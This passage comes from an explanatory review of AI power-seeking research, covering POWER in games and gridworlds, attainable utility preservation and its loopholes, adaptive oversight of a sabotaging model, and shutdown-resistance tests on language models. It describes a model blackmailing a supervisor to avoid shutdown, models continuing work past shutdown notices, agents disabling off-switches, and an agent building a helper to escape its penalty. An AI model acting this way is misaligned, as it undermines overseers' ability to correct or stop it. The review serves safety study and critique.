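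Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is to argue that an agent can best preserve its options by taking as many resources as possible, both to use them and to stop people from using them against it. He replies that an agent could value its options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is to point out that agents tend to seek POWER. But an agent has POWER when it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

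Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His point about how strongly an agent values its options is less convincing for an agent that places no value on people. In the example with the plots, B loses twice as much POWER as A gains, but B's loss plays no part in A's decision. Even if A values options only weakly, it will take the plot as long as it gains more than A itself loses. Thorstad's reply works if the agent cares about people to some extent or if harming them has a downside for the agent. An observer can't determine whether either is true by counting options.

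He also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. For example, in another made-up version of the plots, B makes three kinds of goods, and A can trade for any one of them instead of settling on a plot. A now has five possible outcomes, and its POWER is 5/6. If A drives B away, it gains B's two plots but loses all three goods, which leaves it with four outcomes and a POWER of 4/5. Driving B away is best for only two-sevenths of A's goals, those for which one of B's plots is better than every other outcome.

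If B made only one kind of good, driving B away would raise A's POWER from 3/4 to 4/5. So whether driving people away would raise an agent's POWER depends on whether they offer it more than they keep from it. People may offer a great deal to an AI that relies on them to run power stations and make computer chips. The balance could shift if the AI learned to do those things itself, or if people were likely to switch it off. Tarsney's result that power can't rank all of an agent's options is relevant because a world with people and a world without them each allow some things that the other doesn't.

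### POWER in games

Going beyond these examples requires a definition of POWER for several agents. In an MDP, an agent's prospects depend only on its current state and its own plan, but when other agents are present, its prospects also depend on what they do. For example, you can achieve far more on a team project if your teammates follow your orders than if they sabotage your work.

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) defines POWER for games in which each player privately receives a goal, drawn from a distribution that everyone knows, and all players then act at the same time. A player's POWER is the highest expected reward it could get for each possible goal, averaged over those goals, with everyone else's strategies held fixed. A player can have a lot of POWER and still play badly, because the definition uses its best response rather than its actual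 strategy.

Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. This is because a player's POWER is at least as high as the reward it expects from its actual strategy, and the two are equal only if that strategy is a best response. The players' expected rewards add up to c, so their POWER can't add up to less.

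In a coin game, for example, A and B each show heads or tails. A gets 1 if the coins match, and B gets 1 if they don't.

| How they play | A's POWER | B's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A shows heads three-quarters of the time, B half the time | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| Both show heads half the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When both always show heads, A wins every time. But B could also win every time by switching to tails, so both have a POWER of 1. In the middle row, A's predictable play gives B POWER. As both players improve, they lose the ability to exploit each other's mistakes, and total POWER falls.

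One commenter thought it obvious that playing better limits what opponents can achieve. Another found it odd that, under this definition, total POWER is highest when all players play badly. Turner defended the definition but admitted that he had first expected total POWER to be constant.

The theorem matches part of the intuition behind the catastrophic convergence conjecture, since competition for POWER becomes tighter as agents become more capable. But it assumes that the players' interests are completely opposed, which isn't true of the two landowners, because both can be happy with plots they already own. Showing that an AI and humanity are in something like a constant-sum game would already establish most of what is needed to show that the AI is dangerous.

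Stavrianos also considers the opposite extreme, in which all players receive the same reward. He suspects that each player would then have as much POWER as if everyone else did what that player wanted, but this requires a further condition. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they both keep left, 0.5 if they both keep right and 0 otherwise. If both keep right, neither can gain by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 0.5 even though their interests are identical. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats the two extremes as limiting cases and hypothesises a more general relationship between how well players' goals align and how scarce POWER is.

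### POWER on a grid

Stavrianos's games last a single move. In *Instrumental convergence*, the last of three forum posts, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) report experiments in which two agents move around a grid over many steps. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI.

A game can have several Nash equilibria, each giving the agents different amounts of POWER, so Harris uses a fixed order of learning to avoid having to choose between them:

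1. The human agent learns an optimal policy for each of its possible goals while the AI moves at random.
2. The human's policies stay fixed, and the AI learns the best response to each of them for each of its own goals.
3. Each agent's POWER at a given pair of positions is its average reward per step from the next step onwards, when both follow the policies they have learned.

The order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed. It also means that the human never adapts to the AI.

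If the two agents' POWER is positively correlated across all pairs of positions, positions that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other. On a 3×3 grid, the correlation is 1 when both agents always have the same goal. The human then has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when their positions are swapped (0.914), because the AI is better at pursuing their shared goal.

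When the agents' goals are statistically independent, the correlation drops to about −0.5. The human has less POWER when the AI is in the centre, where the AI has more moves available. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because the agents' interests conflict even though their goals are unrelated. He gave the agents identical goals some of the time and independent goals the rest, to see how much overlap would remove the conflict. The correlation reached zero when the goals matched about 20 per cent of the time.

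The last post moves the agents to a maze with 31 open squares. It compares a rule that lets the agents pass through each other with one that prevents them from occupying the same square. All the goals are independent.

| Discount rate | Correlation if they can overlap | Correlation if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Physical contact reduces conflict between short-sighted agents but increases it between farsighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lose moves when they stand next to each other, so both have more POWER when they are apart. A farsighted AI has the most POWER when it is close enough to trap the human in the maze's dead-end corridor. As Harris and simonsdsuo increased γ, signs of this appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9.

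The trapped human looks like a small version of what the catastrophic convergence conjecture predicts, but the design of the experiments makes conflict more likely. Each agent has a separate random reward for every possible pair of positions, so when the AI moves one square, the human faces a completely different set of rewards even if it stays where it is. The AI's goals depend as much on the human's position as on its own, which gives it a direct interest in controlling the human's movements. The agents' goals are "independent" in the sense that they are unrelated to each other, but each agent's rewards still depend on where the other agent is.

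Suppose instead that each agent's reward depended only on its own square and that the agents could pass through each other. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, so the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all pairs of positions would be exactly zero, as if they lived in the separate halves of Turner's universe. The negative correlations in the experiments without physical contact therefore come from the assumption that each agent's reward depends on the other's position. Real agents often affect each other's prospects by using the same land or electricity, but how much they do varies from case to case.

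Harris and simonsdsuo describe their conclusions as based on anecdotal examples, and note that real rewards are often much sparser than the uniform ones they used. In a comment thread, Harris also agreed that the model isn't very informative about agents with imperfect information. Two agents might want to build the same house, but each might fear that the other would get it wrong and start gathering resources to protect itself. The model can't be used to predict whether they would fight, because its AI always knows exactly what the human will do. Harris and simonsdsuo say it would be more interesting to find environments where agents with independent goals don't come into conflict, since these might offer hints about how to align AI systems.

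## Attainable utility preservation as a test and a remedy

Designers can't list every kind of damage that an agent might do without any loss to itself, such as when smoke from landowner A's rubbish ruins B's plot. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant to work without such a list. It penalizes the agent for changing how well it could achieve a few arbitrary goals. Because most damage sets back many goals at once, this penalty might discourage damage that nobody thought of.

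This also makes AUP a test of the attainable utility landscape. If attainable utilities for different goals varied independently, preserving a few would not help preserve the others, and AUP with arbitrary goals would fail.

In Turner's first post on the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), AUP penalises both losses and gains in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. Painting some cars pink has a low impact, but filling the universe with pink cars has a high one, because the agent can't do much else afterwards. Inventing a powerful general-purpose algorithm also has a high impact, because it puts the agent in a better position to achieve almost any goal.

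### The penalty

The designers supply a reward function R for the task and a set of auxiliary reward functions. They also specify an action that counts as doing nothing, called the no-op. For auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the best plan for that goal. The penalty adds up the differences between acting and doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

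The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by a scaling term, usually the sum of the values Q_i(s, no-op). The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where the weight λ sets how much the penalty matters. They loosely interpret λ as the designers' view of how wrong R might be.

Here is a made-up example. A robot can reach its destination by knocking over a vase, which earns 1.0, or by going round it, which earns 0.9. It has three auxiliary goals:

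| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | After breaking the vase | After going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the vase with flowers | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait by the window | 14 | 15 | 14.5 |
| Sit at the charger | 12 | 11 | 11.5 |

The scale is 10 + 14 + 12 = 36. Breaking the vase changes the three values by a total of 12, so its scaled penalty is 12/36, or 0.333. Going round the vase changes them by a total of 1, so its scaled penalty is 1/36, or 0.028. The two options are equally good when λ = 0.1/(0.333 − 0.028), which is about 0.33. At higher values of λ, the robot goes round.

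If λ is above about 32, going round is worse than doing nothing, so the robot never sets off. The designers can choose any value between 0.33 and 32, a wide range because breaking the vase has twelve times the penalty of going round. If going round had a penalty of 0.30, no value of λ would make the robot do it. The robot would break the vase below λ = 3 and stay where it was above 3. AUP therefore needs a penalty that is much larger for damage than for ordinary work.

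The example favors AUP because one of the three goals is about the vase. The experiments used auxiliary goals unrelated to the damage.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in five small grids, where an agent could move in four directions or do nothing. Each grid had a task and a side effect that the task's reward did not account for.

| Level | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
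| Options | Reach the goal square | Pushing a crate into a corner for good |
| Damage | Reach the goal square | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
| Correction | Reach the goal square | Disabling an off-switch that would end the episode after two steps |
| Offset | Save a vase from the end of a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt afterwards |
| Interference | Reach the goal square | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

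In each trial, they drew 30 auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They compared AUP with ordinary reinforcement learning, with versions of AUP that each changed one design choice, and with relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and co-authors that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
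|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

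Correction is the hardest level. The agent can't finish the task without disabling the off-switch, so it passes by letting itself be switched off. Penalizing only decreases in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals doesn't produce this behavior, because an agent that disables the switch can achieve almost any of those goals better than one that is off. Turner and colleagues also penalize increases, so that designers can still stop the agent if they want to fix a mistake in the reward.

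The one-step comparison fails for a different reason. An agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting hardly changes its attainable utilities. For an auxiliary goal that rewards only staying on, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiments' discount rate of 0.996. Full AUP uses a model of the environment to compare disabling the switch and then waiting for several steps with waiting the whole time.

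Reaching the goal square also ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore 1, and the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, however harmless its route. The experiments used a default λ of 0.67.

### What to compare an action with

The obvious baseline for the penalty, the state of the world at the start, gives an agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it. Even the moving hands of a clock would add to its penalty. In Interference, the agent with this baseline went out of its way to stop the pallet.

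The inaction baseline is how things would be now if the agent had never acted. It allows for clocks and pallets but fails in Offset, where the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Once the agent has rescued the vase, it incurs a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares acting now with doing nothing now. The agent incurs a penalty when it rescues the vase, but no further penalty for leaving the vase alone afterward. This baseline works poorly where doing nothing is dangerous. An agent driving a car, for example, would incur a penalty at every step for not crashing. *Attainable Utility Preservation: Empirical Results* (Turner and Ratzlaff, 2020) suggests using a more suitable policy as the baseline, such as one that keeps the car on the road.

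These choices explain the results for relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and counted only decreases. It failed the same two levels as the versions of AUP with those features, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five with AUP's baseline and absolute changes. The gridworlds are good evidence for those two design choices, but they don't show that attainable utility is a better thing to preserve than access to states. Turner and colleagues do claim that AUP needs less computation. Relative reachability requires considering every pair of states, which means a million pairs for a thousand states, while AUP requires learning one set of values per auxiliary goal.

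### Why random goals work

Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good performance in Options. None of them was about crates, and a randomly drawn reward is very unlikely to mean "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues take this result as support for the idea that attainable utilities for different goals are correlated.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a farsighted agent can arrange everything in a room except a vase in N ways and then stay in whichever arrangement it likes. It can reach 2N final states while the vase is whole, since it can still break the vase later, but only N once the vase is broken. For half of all random goals, the best of the 2N states has a whole vase, so breaking it lowers the attainable utility of those goals. The chance that breaking the vase lowers attainable utility for none of five random goals is therefore 1 in 32, however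 many other things are in the room.

The size of the loss is less encouraging, because it shrinks as N grows. By the n/(n + 1) rule, breaking the vase lowers average attainable utility from 2N/(2N + 1) to N/(N + 1), on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is about 0.17 for N = 1, 0.04 for N = 10 and 0.005 for N = 100. At γ = 0.996, a single reversible step can change the attainable utility of a goal by as much as 0.004 on the same scale. With a hundred other arrangements, the penalty for breaking the vase could therefore be close to the penalty for an ordinary step.

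The penalty has a firmer connection with power. Turner and Ratzlaff note that the penalty, averaged over random goals, is at least as large as the expected change in the agent's power compared with doing nothing. This is because the penalty averages the absolute values of the changes in attainable utility, so gains and losses don't cancel as they can in the change in power. An action that greatly changes the agent's power must therefore have a large penalty, though an action can also have a penalty without changing the agent's power.

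### Air molecules

Krakovna has argued that in the real world, random goals would mostly reward particular configurations of air molecules. The penalty would then depend on things people don't care about and would fail to separate high-impact actions from low-impact ones.

The vase calculation makes her worry more precise. If N counts the arrangements of every molecule in the room, and the agent can choose where the molecules go, the loss from breaking the vase is practically zero. If the agent can't choose, the molecules' random rewards average out to about the same amount whether the vase is whole or broken, so the penalty is still tiny.

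An agent that can't perceive molecules would treat all their arrangements as one state, which would help. But Krakovna points out that some things people care about, such as poisonous gas in a room, are also hard to perceive, so designers may not want to limit an agent to human senses. She suggests choosing auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about. She thinks this may not be easy, but is unlikely to be as hard as teaching an agent human values in general. This approach gives up on finding a measure that needs no information about human values.

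Turner replied that his proposal for the real world defines goals over the agent's observations, and that different arrangements of air molecules wouldn't by themselves affect its behaviour. He also argued that the content of the auxiliary goals matters less than it seems, because power helps achieve nearly all of them. A goal that rewards only staying switched on might do as well as a random one. Krakovna agreed that her objection doesn't apply to that goal, since it isn't random. But although the goal is useful for detecting gains in power, it would miss broken vases, because a robot can break any number of them without affecting its chances of being on tomorrow.

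Krakovna raised a related problem about effects that nobody can foresee. Taking a different route to work may change which people are born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. People deal with this by holding each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. An agent under the same rule might have an incentive to pursue its goals through effects that are hard to predict.

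### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved from the gridworlds, which have dozens of states, to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward, and the agent can disturb patterns just by walking near them. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent.

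A random reward for each of billions of states would be hopeless to learn, so the researchers made an auxiliary goal in another way:

1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps.
2. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, to summarise each view of the game as a single number. This number served as the only auxiliary reward.
3. Another network spent a million steps learning how well the agent could achieve that goal from different situations.
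4. The agent then trained on its task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task's reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO | AUP's reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
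| Create grey cells near sources of random yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The researchers also tried penalising the agent for every cell that differed from its initial state. This crude penalty beat AUP on side effects in two of the three tasks without yellow cells, though it earned less reward. Little moves in those tasks unless the agent disturbs it, so the crude penalty was close to the researchers' measure of side effects. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing, while AUP gave some of its best results. The comparison with yellow cells is more important, because most places where people might use a robot also change by themselves.

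One auxiliary goal with no information about green cells thus removed between a quarter and nearly three-quarters of the side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility for many goals, and so usually for whichever one the designers pick. But the goal here wasn't random in the same sense as in the gridworlds, because the autoencoder had learned how views of the game tend to vary. A goal based on a random combination of the pixels cut side effects by 48 per cent in the task with yellow cells but helped only slightly in the others. The choice of auxiliary goal therefore matters, even if the goal doesn't have to be defined in terms of the damage.

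Some of the results don't fit the explanation very well. If attainable utilities are correlated, extra auxiliary goals should be redundant at worst, and in the gridworlds they had reduced side effects. But in SafeLife, four or eight goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers. On some tasks the agent also learned faster with the penalty than PPO did without it. The researchers suggest that the penalty may partly work as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides learning towards the task. If so, some of AUP's success has little to do with preserving options.

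The agents were scored on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but even the worst version of AUP caused fewer than PPO at every number tested. AUP also remained sensitive to λ, and the agent stopped moving when λ was high enough.

### Other agents' options

AUP measures only what the agent itself could do. It can penalise A for the smoke if some auxiliary goal rewards a clean plot for B and A could otherwise have kept that plot clean. If A's auxiliary goals depend only on what it sees, and it never sees B's plot, AUP won't penalise it for the smoke. Turner and Ratzlaff expect AUP to work best for a robot handling nearby objects, and say that effects on the other side of the world seem harder to detect.

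In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) give the agent a share of the reward that others can expect. In one experiment, two agents each need to make a box in a factory with only one key. The first agent learns its policy, while the second follows a fixed one.

| Weight on the second agent's reward | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
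| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

If the first agent gives the other agent almost no weight, it leaves with the key. Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so the first agent returns it once the weight exceeds 1/90. With a weight above 1, it lets the other agent go first.

The designers have to know something about what the other agents value, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to find out. The designers also have to decide how much weight to give each agent. In another example, an agent that gives heavy weight to the owner of a garden spends 50 on a fence to protect it, which forces a third agent to take a longer path. AUP avoids these questions by preserving the agent's own abilities, but it protects other people only to the extent that harm to them affects those abilities.

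### Penalising growth in the agent's own power

The catastrophic convergence conjecture is that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because agents seek power to achieve them. In *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman* (2020), Turner infers from this that designers could prevent catastrophes by stopping an agent from becoming much better able to achieve its own goal.

He argues that separate auxiliary goals wouldn't be reliable for a very capable agent. It might find a way to gain a lot of power for its own purposes while its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goal stayed the same. He therefore uses the task's own reward function as the auxiliary goal, so that there is no second measurement to fool. After several further changes, the penalty is

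λ × max(V_a − V_no-op, 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

Here V(s) is the optimal value of the task's reward function in the current state. V_a and V_no-op are its expected optimal values in the next state, after action a and after doing nothing. The penalty leaves out the reward for the current step, so the agent can collect reward as long as it doesn't improve its future prospects. It also leaves out decreases in optimal value, since following a modest plan often means giving up some ability. The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, and it keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent becomes more powerful.

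A hypothetical factory agent has γ = 0.9. At each step it can make one widget, worth 1, do nothing, or spend the step expanding, after which it can make three widgets per step. An expanded factory is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The ordinary factory is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, because the best plan is to expand immediately. Making a widget leaves the agent with an ordinary factory, just as doing nothing does, so it has no penalty. Expanding raises the value of the next state from 27 to 30, and the denominator is 27 − 0.9 × 27 = 2.7, so its penalty is 1.11λ. Without expanding, the agent can earn 10 in total. To deter expansion, the penalty must reduce the 27 from expanding to below 10, which requires λ above about 15.

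The penalty counts expansion as a gain of only 3, although it triples the factory's output, because an agent that could expand on the next step already counts as nearly as powerful as one that has done so. The same weakness made the one-step comparison fail in Correction. Turner reports that the new scaling helps there. With the original one-step penalty, the agent disables the off-switch whenever λ is 1 or less, while with the new one it does so only when λ is 0.125 or less. But Correction is a single level with about 19 states, and he left open whether the formula would produce the mild behaviour he wanted in richer environments.

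The new penalty can't replace the old one for ordinary side effects. Breaking a vase doesn't make a box-moving robot better at moving boxes, so the robot can do it without penalty. A reader of Turner's post also wondered how the agent could do anything whose reward comes only later. Suppose a room two steps away gives a reward of 1 per step, at γ = 0.9. Each step towards the room raises the agent's attainable utility, first from 8.1 to 9 and then to 10, so the formula penalises ordinary progress as if it were a gain in power. A λ large enough to prevent a takeover might also prevent most long projects.

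Turner's argument also assumed that the designers knew the agent's goal because they had chosen the reward, which he later rejected. If training produces an agent with some other goal, this penalty limits its ability to earn a reward it may not care about, and its ability to get what it does want could still grow.

When he finished *Reframing Impact*, writing as TurnTrout, he gave an 85 per cent chance that the basic idea of penalising gains in power would prevent catastrophe if the conjecture is true. He gave only a 25 per cent chance that there is a simple formula that avoids catastrophe. Most of the objections above are to the formula.

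### The subagent loophole

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, found a more general problem. An agent could build a second agent that pursues the same goal and restricts what the first one can do. The first agent's measured ability would stay low even if the second gained enough power to take over. The penalty applies only to the first agent, so it would not prevent this.

Turner hoped that using the agent's own goal would remove the reason to build such a helper. He argued that if the helper kept the first agent's attainable utility down, the first agent would have given up its own ability to earn more reward. Armstrong replied that the agent could exploit the comparison with inaction. If pausing for a step only delays the helper, and the agent loses as much reward by pausing as by continuing to build, the two options have the same value and building has no penalty. Once the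 helper exists, the first agent can stay inactive forever, also without penalty.

Armstrong sees the helper as one example of the wider problem that an agent can lower its own attainable utility by restricting its future actions. Turner basically agreed, but he remained hopeful because earlier objections to AUP had turned out to concern design details he could change. This one had survived all his other improvements, which he took as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix. The loophole doesn't matter for a robot that can't build other agents, but it is much more serious for the superhuman systems Turner had in mind.

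### Setting the weight

Designers also have to choose λ without knowing how large the penalties will be. Turner's plan was to start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it gradually until the agent does something useful. In the first vase example, the robot would start moving when λ fell to about 32, and it would go around the vase. The plan works if every catastrophic option has a much larger penalty than some useful one, perhaps ten times larger, and λ is lowered in small enough steps. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* reports some experimental support for this procedure.

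A fixed λ can become unsuitable if conditions change. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is running. They also replace the auxiliary goals with "overseers", which can be any source of numerical scores, including weaker AI models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default. After each action the system observes a loss, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates λ:

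new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a safe action lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level when one action in ten is a violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that the default action is always safe and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it. The average can still exceed α early on. If λ starts at 0, η = 0.1, and λ = 1 would make the agent always choose the default, the excess can be up to 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000.

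In a gridworld where the risk of harming animals changes with the seasons, they compared this method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2. Both caused harm on about 22 to 23 per cent of steps, but the adjustable version earned more reward (70 against 62). In a sample run of 70 steps in each season, it did less harm than fixed AUP in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19). Its total harm over the two runs was slightly higher because it controlled how often harm occurred, not how much.

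They also tested the method on 300 real software problems. A stronger model sometimes had secret instructions to put a security flaw in its most thorough solution, and ten weaker models reviewed the candidate solutions.

| Method | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
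| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system hit its targets closely but gave up most of the stronger model's advantage. Choosing at random between the first and last methods, in proportions that let through 5 per cent of flaws, would solve about 13.5 per cent of the problems, so the reviewers' judgement added less than one percentage point to that. The adjustment was more impressive. When the share of sabotaged solutions rose from 20 to 80 per cent partway through, the system with a 5 per cent target accepted flaws 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

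The results were better in a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. With a target of 15 per cent, the agent's violation rate was 12.7 per cent, down from 21.5 without oversight, and its average score was about the same. A random mixture with the same violation rate would have lost about 8 points out of 54. But the researchers picked the default action using a model's labels for the violations, so the system had a good safe option to fall back on in every scene.

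In the software and text-game tests, the overseers scored how suspicious or unethical an action looked, not how it would change anyone's attainable utility. The tests are therefore evidence for AUP's way of combining a penalty with a default action, but provide little evidence about the attainable utility landscape. Overman and Bayati also warn that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, whereas AUP was originally meant to prevent mistakes that nobody could correct afterwards.

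## Evidence from language-model agents

A direct test of the framework would give an agent many different goals in the same environment and count how often it keeps or gains options. The theorems are about the share of goals that favour an action, so one agent with one goal can neither confirm nor refute them. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a well-known example from Anthropic's tests of Claude 4. The model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It then threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The example shows that a model can make such a threat, but we can't tell from one scenario how many other goals would have led it to do the same.

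A count of how often a language model resists shutdown across many goals would still need controls, because the model might resist for several reasons. Experimenters can try to separate these reasons by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible explanation | What experimenters can change |
|---|---|
| Staying on is useful for the model's goal | Make it useless for that goal |
| The model imitates text about AI from its training | Train it on different text, or make the scene less like a story |
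| The instructions are unclear | State which instruction comes first |
| Rewards in training produced a habit | Change what the training rewards |

These explanations can overlap. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks, the resulting habit gives it a reason to stay on until it has finished.

### Two early benchmarks

MACHIAVELLI, the set of text games that Overman and Bayati used, dates from 2023. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), its power score adds up an agent's physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being and social influence, averaged over several playthroughs. An agent that could seize a kingdom but never tries to would have a lot of POWER but might still get a low score.

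According to *AI Deception* (2023), agents that learned the games by reinforcement learning without ethical constraints achieved the most goals and behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between ethics and success. But a game's writers decide which choices to reward. If a story rewards treachery, an agent trained on its rewards will learn treachery, and we learn little about what the agent would do with a different goal in the same story.

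InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 76 tasks covering six behaviours, including shutdown evasion, self-replication and pretending to be aligned. A second language model judges whether each response expresses the reasoning behind such behaviour. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the tasks to follow one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

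| Stage of training | Tasks with instrumental reasoning, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 (25%) |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 29 (38%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46%) |
| Reinforcement learning, final model | 9 (12%) |

The peak at step 200 is doubtful because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the responses. They agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's responses, so the low final figure is more trustworthy. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). If the later versions reasoned for longer, more of their responses would have ended before they proposed anything.

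Taken at face value, the decline is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models more inclined to seek power. But it is weak evidence about agents that work on long projects, because a model rewarded for a single correct answer has no use for money, copies of itself or another day of operation. The benchmark also scores what a model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do in that situation.

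### Shutdown during a maths test

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

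In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) proposed that the models' instructions didn't make clear which one took priority. The user had asked the models to solve all the problems, and shutting down would prevent that. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version.

| Version | Share of episodes in which the model complied |
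|---|---|
| No advance warning of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes first | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the maths is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including the model's attempts to save its answers, so the first figure doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the script 93 per cent of the time. Their clearest instructions also told the model how to comply, because it had sometimes assumed that it should accept shutdown by doing nothing. That explanation may account for part of the jump from 84 to 100 per cent. But o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 episodes of each of the last three versions, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

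Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it often didn't take the threat at face value. The reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in a third of the failures without advance warning, and in 89 per cent of the much rarer failures with it. One commenter on the post compared this to an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, most players will assume they have to find a way round it.

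These results are strong evidence against a fixed desire to survive in this environment. A model with such a desire should have resisted most when it learned that a newer model would replace it, and should have kept resisting after it finished the maths. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete the task.

The results are much weaker evidence against an instrumental incentive. In reward-function terms, telling a model to put shutdown first gives it a different goal, for which shutting down is optimal. Asking it to stop after the maths also removes the reason to stay on. An agent that values staying on only as a means should resist shutdown when it would hinder its goal and comply when it wouldn't, and the models mostly fit this pattern.

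### Narrow and general incentives

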